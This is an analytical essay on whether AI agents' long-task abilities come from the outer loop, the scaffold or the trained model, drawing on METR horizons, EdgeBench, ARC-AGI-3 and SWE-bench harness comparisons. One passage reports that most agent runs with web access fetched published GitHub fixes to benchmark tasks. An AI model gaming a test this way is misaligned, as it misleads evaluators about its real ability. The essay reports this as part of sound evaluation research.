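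To get a usable number, the researchers invented ten benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The estimate fell to 19 minutes, with an interval from eight minutes to an hour. It was nine minutes when they left out the benchmarks on which Astra had scored almost perfectly. Their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes. But nobody has observed those zeros, and the estimate depends on how many are added. With three invented benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, it is 43 minutes and the interval reaches five hours, so the upper end is less certain than the lower.

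Astra's performance also varies widely by task, which a single number doesn't show. Its horizon was about 24 minutes on competition mathematics and about 15 seconds on KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle on a grid. It got 55% of the abstract pattern puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 right, against 1% for GPT-5.5, but on sudoku it improved only from 25% to 31%.

Astra also made no errors on chains of up to ten lookups, in which each result determines what to look up next. GPT-5.5 got 63% of these right. The lookups must be done in sequence, and a network of fixed depth can do only a limited number of sequential steps in one pass. Kahn (2026), the AI editor of *Fortune*, reported that part of Astra's network uses the looped design that Popescu and colleagues studied, in which a block of layers runs several times within a forward pass. Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical explainers on language models, treated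 this as rumour.

Even meaningless text can improve a model's accuracy. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose 12 percentage points from 77%. The numbers held no information about the problem, but each gave the network another position at which to compute in parallel. On graduate-level science questions the gain was about four points, and on one set of numerical strategy questions, adding ten numbers lowered accuracy by 14 points.

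### Horizons for agents in a loop

METR's agents work in a tool loop over many steps, up to a limit on tokens and time. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the example discussed in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). These figures come from METR's own scaffolds, which Claude Code and Codex did not beat in a comparison by METR (2026).

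By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore used new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). On those with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. Citing The Information, Faisal puts Astra among the models that can finish about a working week of work in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which would be closer to 40 hours, but the 27-hour figure is safer.

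The two scales are hard to match exactly. GPT-5.5 is on METR's running list of models without a horizon, so its three minutes in one pass can only be compared with the 137 minutes that GPT-5, an older model, reaches in a loop. That ratio is about 46. For Astra, the ratio is between about 40 and 110, based on 15 to 40 minutes in one pass and 27 hours in a loop, if Astra is near the top of METR's range.

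Horizons have also grown faster in a loop than in one pass. METR (2026) put the doubling time for looped agents at 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues now put it at about 3.6 months. At the recent rate, an agent's horizon grows tenfold in a year, while the one-pass trend in *Think Fast* was a doubling each year. Astra does not fit that slower trend, since it appears to have gained several doublings on GPT-5.5 within months. The two models' intervals overlap, though, so the size of the jump is unclear.

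METR's trend is more reliable than its individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times are systematically off by as much as people differ from one another.

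### Why the ratio is only indicative

Most of METR's tasks are impossible in a single forward pass because one pass yields one token, and a working program takes hundreds or thousands. Part of the gap therefore reflects the difference between answering a question and producing something, so a ratio of 40 or 100 is weaker evidence than it seems that the loop adds a new kind of ability.

The tasks differ in other ways too. The questions in *Think Fast* contain everything the model needs, whereas METR's agents have to find things out by running code and reading the errors. METR also chooses long tasks that can't be split into independent pieces. These tasks favour a system that can act and then look at the result.

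The two figures also differ in three ways at once, because the looped agent can write out its reasoning, it has tools, and a program calls it repeatedly. Written reasoning fits inside one call, and it alone could explain much of the gap, since Merrill and Sabharwal's results show that it has a large effect in theory.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. If the same holds for questions answered in one pass,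 Astra's advance on GPT-5.5 is smaller than it looks, and most of the remaining distance to 27 hours is in the range where difficulty rises faster with task length.

METR's looped figures may also overstate what agents do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's newer tasks also suggest an overstatement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The longest measured horizons for loops are on tasks where a program can check the answer.

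### What a clean test would need

A controlled test would give the same model the same tasks and token budget, and vary only whether it uses the budget in one long call or across many calls.

Tools make it difficult to compare one pass with a loop. A model can use a tool's result only if it gets another call in which to read it, so removing the loop also keeps the tools from fully working. An experimenter can put likely results, such as a test report, into the prompt beforehand, but then the experimenter chooses the results instead of the model. The cleanest comparison would have no tools in either group, and a separate comparison could then measure what tools add.

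Token budgets are also hard to match. A tool loop resends its transcript with each call, so two systems that write the same number of tokens can read very different numbers. A test has to hold one of these counts equal or report both. Its tasks also have to fit within a single call, which rules out the very long tasks people build loops for.

The arithmetic experiment by Qiao and colleagues comes close to isolating the loop's effect, but the model in the loop was also instructed to do one operation at a time. A single call with the same instruction might have narrowed the loop's lead on long expressions.

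### Scores over many hours

Another way to isolate the loop's effect is to keep it running and measure how much the extra time improves results. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance, did this with 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. Each agent worked for at least 12 hours, and the scaffold would resume the run if the agent stopped early.

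The agent edits files and runs its own tests in a container, an isolated computing environment. When it submits its work, a server copies the files into a separate container, runs hidden tests there and returns a score or a diagnosis. The scaffold also scores the files at regular intervals without showing the agent the result.

One task was to reproduce the analysis of the first detected gravitational wave from the original detector data. A GPT-5.5 agent raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100 over 12 hours. It made 224 submissions, of which only 27 improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The judge scored each component separately, which gave the agent feedback that a single call would not have had. The largest jump came after these scores showed that the weak part was the motion of the source. The agent then concentrated on the masses of the source and raised that component's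 score from 64 to 89 in one hour and 17 submissions.

Zhu and colleagues ran five models three times on every task and averaged each run's best score so far:

| Hours | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 29.0 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
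| 10 | 50.9 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 36.5 | 30.9 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

Scores levelled off early. Every model reached at least 69% of its 12-hour score within two hours. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between hours two and four, but 0.4 in the last two hours. The choice of model mattered more than the extra time. After two hours, Opus 4.8 scored almost as high as GPT-5.4 did after twelve, and GPT-5.5 had passed DeepSeek's final score.

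A three-parameter formula fits these averages closely:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

This is the same family of curve that METR uses, but here $t$ is the agent's running time. $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, and $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which the score reaches half that ceiling. GPT-5.5's scores at 2, 6 and 12 hours imply a ceiling of about 60, a midpoint of about 50 minutes and a $\beta$ of about 0.54. On that curve, GPT-5.5 would reach about 55 after 72 hours, so it would gain fewer points between hours 12 and 72 than it did between hours 2 and 6.

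The shape stayed the same in longer runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks. Zhu and colleagues caution that the ceiling describes the range they fitted and may not be an absolute limit.

They explain the curve by treating a task as a network of parts, in which each solved part makes its neighbours easier to solve. If $x$ is the share of the attainable score already won, progress needs both solved parts to build on and unsolved parts to win, which gives

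$$\frac{dx}{d\log t} = \beta x(1-x)$$

The curve uses the logarithm of time because, in their model, each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching. This explanation is plausible, but the fit is weak evidence for it because three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with average errors of 0.40 points against 0.39 for this one. Single tasks also behave quite differently from the average, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. The flattening is well established, since a curve that rose steadily with the logarithm of time had nearly twice the error.

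An agent's best score can rise over time because the agent builds on its earlier work, or because more independent tries give it more chances to get lucky. To separate these effects, Zhu and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, keeping nothing between them, and only the best attempt counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts averaged 36.1.

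This is the closest thing to a clean test on long tasks, since the model, tasks and hours are the same. But each two-hour attempt was itself a long tool loop, so the comparison removes only the state carried over between attempts. It also holds time equal, but not tokens. The 6.9 points are therefore the value of keeping earlier work, which a loop makes possible but does not guarantee.

How much a loop achieves also depends on the model inside it. Zhu and colleagues measured how much each model gained in two hours on 18 tasks where the models' first submissions scored about 7 points. The gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Newer models did not always submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions improved on their best score so far.

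The amount of text a model can read in a single call still matters in a long run. Zhu and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with context windows of 200,000 and one million tokens, and both versions could keep files and notes. The version with the larger window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, so notes on disk did not fully replace text that the model could read in one call.

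## The objection that the loop only moves the unspecified part elsewhere

The agents in ByteDance's experiments improved their work for hours, but they had test scores and saved files as well as a loop. A sceptic can accept those gains and still deny that the loop produced them. The instruction "keep going until the task is done" describes the desired result but not how to reach it.

An undated essay, *(Train Time) Recurrence as a necessary condition for General Intelligence*, argues that developers train a model without recurrence and then hope that an endless loop will "magically" make it able to compute anything. It also predicts that models trained on existing proofs will never learn a new way to prove theorems. That prediction now looks wrong, because GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *How enabling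 two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). But the complaint about the loop doesn't depend on the prediction.

### The argument in premises

The objection can be set out in four steps:

1. "Repeat until done" names no method for doing a task.
2. To finish a task, a system needs a way to choose each next step, keep the right information between steps, and recognise success.
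3. The instruction to repeat provides none of these, so they must come from the model, the rest of the scaffold, a verifier or a person.
4. Crediting the success to the loop therefore only renames what needed explaining.

Ralph fits this description well, since Bash only restarts the agent and everything else comes from the model, the files, the tests and Huntley.

The first three steps are hard to deny, but the conclusion does not always follow from them. For example, a program can generate every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and run a proof checker on each. If a theorem has a proof, the program will eventually find it. The rule for choosing the next string is trivial, the program only has to store its current position, and the checker tests whether the string proves the theorem. Every part is simple and well understood, and the program finds proofs mainly by repeating these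 steps.

A blind loop can have a complete method and still be useless because it would take too long. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about $10^{170}$ strings of length 100, and the loop has no good way to choose which to try next.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, describes turn-based puzzle games in which players have to work out both the rules and the goal. In one game, random button presses win the opening level once in 355 attempts, so a loop that plays randomly until it wins would need that many attempts on average. The foundation deliberately makes opening levels easy. For acceptance, it generally requires that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, and it checks that a million random steps do not get through the later levels. Repetition alone can pass that opening level, but the rest of the game requires better than random play.

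### The comparison with homunculi

Philosophers of mind have a similar problem. Suppose someone explains vision by saying that a homunculus, a little man in the head, looks at an image of the world. They still have to explain how the homunculus sees, which is the question they started with.

Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, connects this to Molière's joke about explaining a sleeping potion by its "dormative virtue". According to Sober, Attneave, Fodor and Dennett argued that an explanation can avoid this emptiness only if it breaks a mental capacity into more rudimentary parts. Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, describes the full procedure, in which the parts get progressively "stupider" until they are not intelligent at all.

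Most of a coding agent's scaffold passes this test easily. One piece of code looks for a tool request and another appends a file, and neither needs any intelligence. But the model chooses the next step and often decides when the work is finished, so it has much of the intelligence that the loop was supposed to explain. One can break the model down further, into layers and then into multiplications and additions that need no intelligence, but that explains the model without involving the outer loop.

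Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation fails if it relies on a clever part. Figdor argues that finding the same capacity at a lower level is not a fallacy. Dennett wrote in Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008) that he had stopped the regress of homunculi too early. He had come to think that brain cells compete vigorously with one another, unlike most of the body's cells, which probably do routine jobs.

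An explanation can be informative even when the parts it describes are intelligent. A description of who reports, edits and prints a newspaper explains how it comes out every day, although all of those people are intelligent. In the same way, a loop can help explain how a capable model gets through a long job, but it cannot explain why the model can do the individual steps.

### An untrained network in a universal loop

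The strongest evidence for the objection comes from *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026), which showed that both a trained language model and a network with random weights can run any algorithm in a suitable loop.

They used a smaller version of the Lag system from Schuurmans's earlier proof. It has 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, each of which turns a pair of symbols into one new symbol or, in 14 cases, two. As before, a model that applies every rule correctly can simulate a universal Turing machine.

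For the trained model, Lewandowski and colleagues used a version of Llama 4, which Meta lets anyone download. They wrote each symbol as a pair of tokens and put all the rules in the system prompt. An automated search then revised the prompt, using the rules the model had got wrong as feedback. With the final prompt and random sampling turned off, Llama applied all 1,857 rules correctly. The task only required it to find a pair in a long list and return the matching output, which takes no knowledge of Turing machines.

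An untrained network cannot follow written instructions, so Lewandowski and colleagues gave it no prompt and trained a codebook instead. A codebook assigns each symbol a vector, a list of numbers that the network takes as input. The procedure works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each of the two symbols into a vector.
2. The frozen network, whose random weights never change, combines the two vectors and outputs a new one.
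3. The system rounds this output to the nearest vector in the codebook.
4. A decoder turns that vector back into a symbol.

Training adjusted only the encoder and decoder. Every update used all 1,857 rules, and each run had up to 20,000 updates, though some succeeded after about 1,000. Lewandowski and colleagues tried three designs, including an attention network and a recurrent network, from 30 random starting points. The method could fail below a certain size, which depended on the design, but every run succeeded with vectors of 64 numbers.

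An untrained network in this loop can in principle run any program that Llama can, but it can't fix a failing test when asked. Since both systems are universal, universality cannot explain the difference between them. The simplest argument for the loop, that a system is capable because it can compute anything, therefore fails.

The objection does not show that the loop is unimportant, since neither system is universal without it. Similarly, every laptop can jump back to an earlier instruction and repeat it, and nearly all useful software relies on this. Chess programs would not work without the jump, even though it does not explain why one program beats another.

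### How much the codebook does

The word "untrained" is a little misleading here, because the system also includes a trained codebook. A reader could fairly ask whether the random network does anything.

The codebook has room to store the rules. Choosing one of 249 symbols takes about 8 bits, so the outputs of all 1,857 rules take about 15,000 bits. A codebook with 250 entries (one for each symbol and one for a halt signal) of 64 numbers each contains 16,000 numbers, which at 32 bits each is more than thirty times the space needed. Training used every rule, so the result doesn't show whether the network could apply a rule it wasn't trained on. The proof doesn't require this, since there are no other rules.

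But the codebook cannot produce the correct output alone, because the encoder handles one symbol at a time and the output depends on two. Only the frozen network combines them. It mixes two vectors in an arbitrary but fixed way, and training finds codes for which the mixture gives the correct output.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tested more directly what a random network can contribute. They froze the middle layers of small transformers at their random starting values and trained only the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, these networks scored 100% on four tasks: addition modulo 199, ten-digit addition, looking up an item in a list, and checking whether brackets balance. The modular addition test used sums absent from the training data, so the network had not just memorised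 the answers. With vectors of 16 numbers, the score on modular addition fell to 1.3%.

Zhong and Andreas also had networks memorise a table of random associations, with no pattern to exploit. A fully trained network got 81% of the entries right and stored 2.9 bits per parameter. The random one got 5% and stored 0.4 bits per trained parameter. So the right codes can bring out a computation that a random network already performs, but the codes themselves have to store arbitrary facts, and they do so poorly. The Lag rules probably fall between these cases, because a compiler generated them from a Turing machine and they follow patterns.

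Random networks are good enough for a proof of universality, but a trained network is a much better starting point for particular tasks. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compared six frozen layers from Google's trained Gemma 4 model with a frozen random network of the same width. On copying and addition, the random network learned something but levelled off at a higher loss than the Gemma layers. On a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule, the random network's training loss stayed at chance level for 50,000 steps.

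The codebook is an example of what the sceptic describes, since its rules in this experiment came from training the encoder and decoder. But this is not suspicious, because the codebook is a finished list of numbers that anyone could inspect and run.

### Programmability

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training gives a model no new computational power in this sense. Instead, it improves programmability, which is how easily someone can make the system do what they want by giving it a suitable input. Schuurmans (2025) likewise argues in *Language Models and Computation* that natural language provides new ways to elicit behaviour without changing what is computable.

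Suppose someone wants to sort a list of names. They can type the list into Llama and ask for it in alphabetical order. To use the random network, they would have to write a sorting program for a particular Turing machine, translate it into Lag symbols, encode these with the codebook, and wait through an enormous number of steps. Both systems can sort the list, but a person has to supply the random network with a sorting method, whereas Llama learned one in training.

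Programmability therefore measures how much the user can leave unspecified. Lewandowski and colleagues interpret fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as ways to reduce the need for carefully written prompts, and reasoning models as, in effect, searching for better prompts on their own. An outer loop could also let users specify less, since they can give a goal and leave many of the steps to the system. This would make the loop valuable without making it a source of new computations.

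Lewandowski and colleagues go too far if they treat every failure as the result of a bad prompt. They say that universality guarantees a prompt for any computable behaviour, so a model's failures do not reveal a limit on what it can compute. This is true in principle, but the prompt may contain the whole solution. If a conjecture has a proof, a prompt can include the proof and ask the model to copy it, but nobody would credit the model with solving the conjecture. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that useful prompts can be hard to find and that the computation required limits what people can elicit in practice. Those difficulties matter more than the guarantee when judging a model's ability.

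### The developer's share

If a prompt can contain the solution, so can a scaffold. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, made the general argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), before anyone built today's agents. He distinguishes two kinds of generalization. A system shows system-centric generalization if it handles situations that are new to it, and developer-aware generalization only if those situations are also new to its developer.

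For example, an engineer might study a type of IQ question, work out how to solve it and write the method as a program. The program can then answer new questions of that type, but according to Chollet, "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". A researcher named Evans did this in the 1960s with ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests.

Developers can put such knowledge in many parts of a scaffold. Huntley's prompt includes an instruction to search the existing code before writing anything, because Huntley had seen what went wrong without it. When the loop then avoids duplicating work, Huntley deserves some of the credit.

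Chollet's argument applies to the model too. He describes how a system can gain skill at a task without general intelligence, through built-in prior knowledge or more training data. A sceptic who uses the argument against the scaffold cannot credit the model instead unless the model succeeds on tasks that neither it nor its developers had prepared for.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested how well hand-built harnesses work on games they were not built for. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of its public games, then tried them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that performance with specially engineered harnesses is a poor measure of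 progress towards general intelligence, because success on familiar games does not transfer to unfamiliar ones.

Both conditions in this test had an outer loop, since even without a special harness, a program called the model after every move and carried its whole reply forward to the next turn. The 97-point difference therefore came from what surrounded the loop. This is good evidence for the objection, but it doesn't fully support the foundation's conclusion. The game with the large gain was not one of the three that the foundation lists as targets, so the harness seems to have helped in at least one other game. A strategy that suits some games and not others would produce the same pattern.

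People in online forums have made a similar case about commercial agents. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 post, asked whether scaffolding could make up for weaknesses in language models' reasoning, and noted that early agents such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI had been underwhelming. One commenter compared heavy scaffolding to the Egyptian army in 1973, which fought well until it ran out of the movements its commanders had scripted and drilled in advance.

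The commenter also gave a software example. Suppose a job requires both writing and debugging code, and a model is good at writing it but hopeless at debugging. A developer can choose jobs where the debugging is easy, divide them into small steps, run many attempts and pass the failures to people. The system then does valuable work, although the model still cannot debug. The commenter argued that much of economically valuable intelligence is the ability to build this scaffolding oneself, which many people would call agency.

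Another commenter replied that a large scaffold does not have to be narrow. A good text editor helps with many kinds of tasks, and eyes help people think without making them less intelligent. This seems right, since the amount of help matters less than whether it contains answers to the particular task. In Chollet's terms, a general tool adds little of the developer's knowledge about any one problem, while a script written for that problem may add nearly all of it.

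### When moving the problem is harmless

The objection is much weaker if the unspecified part has moved somewhere specified. A trained model is a fixed list of numbers, its scaffold is fixed code, and its notes are files that anyone can read. If such a system completes a new task without help, then everything that did the work is inside it. Nobody fully understands how the model's weights produce its behaviour, but that does not mean something outside the system is doing the work.

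In OpenAI's experiment with the ARC games, moving the unspecified part elsewhere did no harm. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see recent moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

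These results support the second premise, because what the system kept between steps clearly mattered. But the settings that kept it are part of a general method for managing memory. They contain no knowledge of the games, and OpenAI uses the same ones in ChatGPT and Codex.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect on games it does not publish. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in one that preserved its reasoning and used compaction. The higher score also cost less, about \$17,000 instead of \$26,000. ARC Prize now reports the two harnesses separately. By November 2026, its *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with scores above 97%. Models evidently no longer needed some of the strategy that researchers had written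 into a special harness for Opus 4.6.

Moving the unspecified part elsewhere is a problem when a person sets the goals, divides the work into steps or supplies the checks, and the description of the system leaves that person out. This can happen even in a careful experiment. In the gravitational-wave task from *EdgeBench*, people designed the component scores that helped the agent decide where to look. The task would have been harder if the agent had received only a pass or fail result.

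A person can also help during the run by restarting a stalled agent with a better prompt or deleting a bad plan. That person is then making some of the decisions about continuing. If only the hours of work and the finished product are recorded, the loop gets credit for that person's judgement.

The objection is also wrong if it assumes that every ability must belong to one of the parts. Someone who knows the multiplication table and the rules for carrying can multiply two 100-digit numbers on paper. Few people could do it in their heads, and paper alone can't do it, so the ability belongs to the person, the rules and the paper together.

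A computer combines a processor and a memory in the same way. Garrison (2024) argues in *Memory makes computation universal, remember?* that universal computation requires repeatedly updating a state and reliably accessing past results, and nothing more. Schuurmans's first system had this structure, since neither its model nor its restricted scaffold was universal without the growing memory. A loop can therefore contribute to an ability that neither the model nor the files have separately.

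But the rules of long multiplication give the method in full, so it is clear how small steps add up to a correct answer. An equivalent explanation of a coding agent would include the loop, but it would also need evidence that the model chooses useful steps often enough, that the files preserve what later steps need, and that the checks catch mistakes.

### Where the views part

People who hold the three views can agree that the systems work, that they need memory, and that a better model helps. They should expect different results from experiments that change one part at a time:

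| Experiment | If the loop adds a new kind of ability | If the loop only moves the unspecified part | If the trained model has the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an open-ended loop with a preset number of calls, keeping the model, memory, tools and total tokens the same | The open-ended loop completes tasks that the preset number does not | The results are about the same, because the memory and checks matter more | The results are about the same, and one long call often does nearly as well when the task fits |
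| Use a fixed scaffold on tasks its developers have never seen | The gain carries over to many tasks and models | Most of the gain disappears | The gain carries over when the model is good enough to use the scaffold |
| Remove plans, task divisions and checks that people wrote | The loop still makes long tasks possible | Performance collapses until people put them back | Strong models replace much of what people supplied |
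| Put better models in the same minimal loop | Weaker models catch up if they get more turns | Scores rise little until people add more to the scaffold | Scores rise without changes to the scaffold |

None of these experiments is decisive alone. A strong model might replace a person's plan only because its training data included many similar plans, and a preset number of calls might work only because someone chose it after seeing how long the task took. To rule out these explanations, the experimenters have to use tasks that are new to both the developers and the model, and choose the limits in advance.

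The ARC games provide some evidence for the last row. In the foundation's minimal loop, the score rose from 0.5% for Opus 4.6 in the spring of 2026 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July and 62.7% for Astra in September. Nobody had added game strategies to that loop, so most of the improvement must have come from the models.

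## The view that the trained model, not the loop, holds the ability

In the spring of 2023, Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT and Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI. Both programs called OpenAI's models in an outer loop much like the ones in use today. They made autonomous agents briefly famous, but neither finished much. Similar loops around later models complete tasks that take people many hours, which suggests that the earlier models lacked an ability the later ones have.

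### From AutoGPT to hundred-line loops

AutoGPT prompted the model to return its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command, such as searching the web or writing a file. The program ran the command, saved the result and called the model again. By default the user approved each command, but could switch to a continuous mode without approvals. The model ended the run by issuing a command that declared the task complete.

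BabyAGI kept a to-do list. On each pass, one call carried out the first task, another wrote new tasks based on the result, and a third reordered the list. The original script was just over a hundred lines long. It ran until someone interrupted it, and it never checked whether it had met its objective.

Users of both programs complained of agents that repeated the same search, forgot what they had finished, or kept planning without producing anything.

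A current agent can be just as simple. mini-SWE-agent, which its developers describe as a 100-line program, gives the model only a command line and does not shorten the transcript. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in this loop, with an average of \$1.29 and under ten minutes per task. The benchmark has 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check the agent's changes.

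Some agents look up the answers to such tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) allowed web access in early trials, and 71% of the runs by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) blocked every connection except the one to the model, and Kimi K3 still solved 97.5% of the 642 tasks in mini-SWE-agent. Kimi K3 may have seen some of the fixes in training, which blocking the network cannot prevent.

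The same holds for longer tasks. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours in the plain ReAct loop.

More than the models' skill has changed since 2023, so the history is not a controlled experiment. GPT-4 originally had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, while some current models accept a million. AutoGPT's users also tended to set vague goals, and no hidden tests defined success. Liu and Han made a fairer comparison by running different models in the same loop on 45 SWE-bench tasks that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour. In mini-SWE-agent, the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 15 tasks in one run and 13 in another, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37.

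### How training puts loop skills into the weights

OpenAI trained GPT-4 mainly to answer people in conversation, so AutoGPT's developers had to explain in the prompt how to plan, act and review. Developers now train models inside tool-use loops.

In supervised fine-tuning, they collect transcripts of successful runs and train the model to predict what the agent wrote at each step. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, a verifier scores the results, and training makes the outputs in successful runs more likely. A basic version changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

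$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model outputs $a_t$ given the text $s_t$. $R$ is the reward for the whole run, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward of several attempts at the same task.

Suppose a model tries to fix a bug eight times and passes the tests twice, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The baseline is the average reward, 0.25, so each successful run gets a weight of $+0.75$ and each failed run gets $-0.25$. The update raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the successful runs, including requests to read a file or rerun the tests. It leaves out the tools' replies because the model did not write them.

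The update also covers the last output of each run, which contains no tool request. A run that ends before the bug is fixed gets no reward, so training makes stopping early less likely. The program still carries out the decision to continue, but the weights now contain much of the judgement behind it.

This supports the view that the model holds the ability. But the model acquired these skills by practising in a loop, so a developer may need a loop to train such a model, even if the finished model needs only a very simple one to use the skills.

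Some of these skills also depend on the scaffold used in training. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's transcripts lost up to 29 points in another, while models without that fine-tuning varied far less. The strongest general models seem less sensitive to the scaffold. Of the 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Anthropic's own Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode, an open-source agent. However, METR noticed that GPT-5 often ended fully automated runs in Codex by offering further help, as in a conversation, although there was no user.

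### Splitting a score into parts

To compare the contributions of models and scaffolds, researchers run several models in several scaffolds. They can then write the score of model $m$ in scaffold $h$ on run $r$ as

$$y_{mhr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhr}$$

The term $\mu$ is the average score over all combinations of model and scaffold. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is how far a model's average lies above or below $\mu$, and the scaffold effect $\beta_h$ is the same for a scaffold. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is positive when a model and a scaffold do better together than their separate effects predict. The term $\varepsilon_{mhr}$ is rerun noise, the variation in score between runs of the same model in the same scaffold.

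Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice for each combination. The minimal harness had no way to compress the transcript, retry a failed tool call or check the work. The improved one added compression and retries. The full one also checked every step, monitored for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

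| Average score (%) | Minimal | Improved | Full | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Harness's average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

GPT-5.4 scores 63.5 in the full harness, compared with an overall average of 58.1. The model adds 0.9 points to that average and the harness adds 5.1, but the combination scores 0.6 points lower than those two effects predict.

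The variance, or mean squared effect, is 0.6 for the model, 16.7 for the harness and 1.8 for the interaction. The harness therefore accounts for 88% of the variation in the table. Zhang and colleagues put the ratio of harness variance to model variance at 7.8, with the interaction included in both.

Averaging two runs reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Liu and Han found that rerunning hard tasks with nothing changed gave a different outcome on 13% of them. If that rate applied here, noise alone would give each score in the table a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Noise of that size could produce all of the model effects and most of the interaction, but not the ten-point gain from the minimal harness to the full one. Zhang and colleagues also count six cases in which two models swap rank between harnesses. Three of these depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt in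 200.

### Swaps that make little difference

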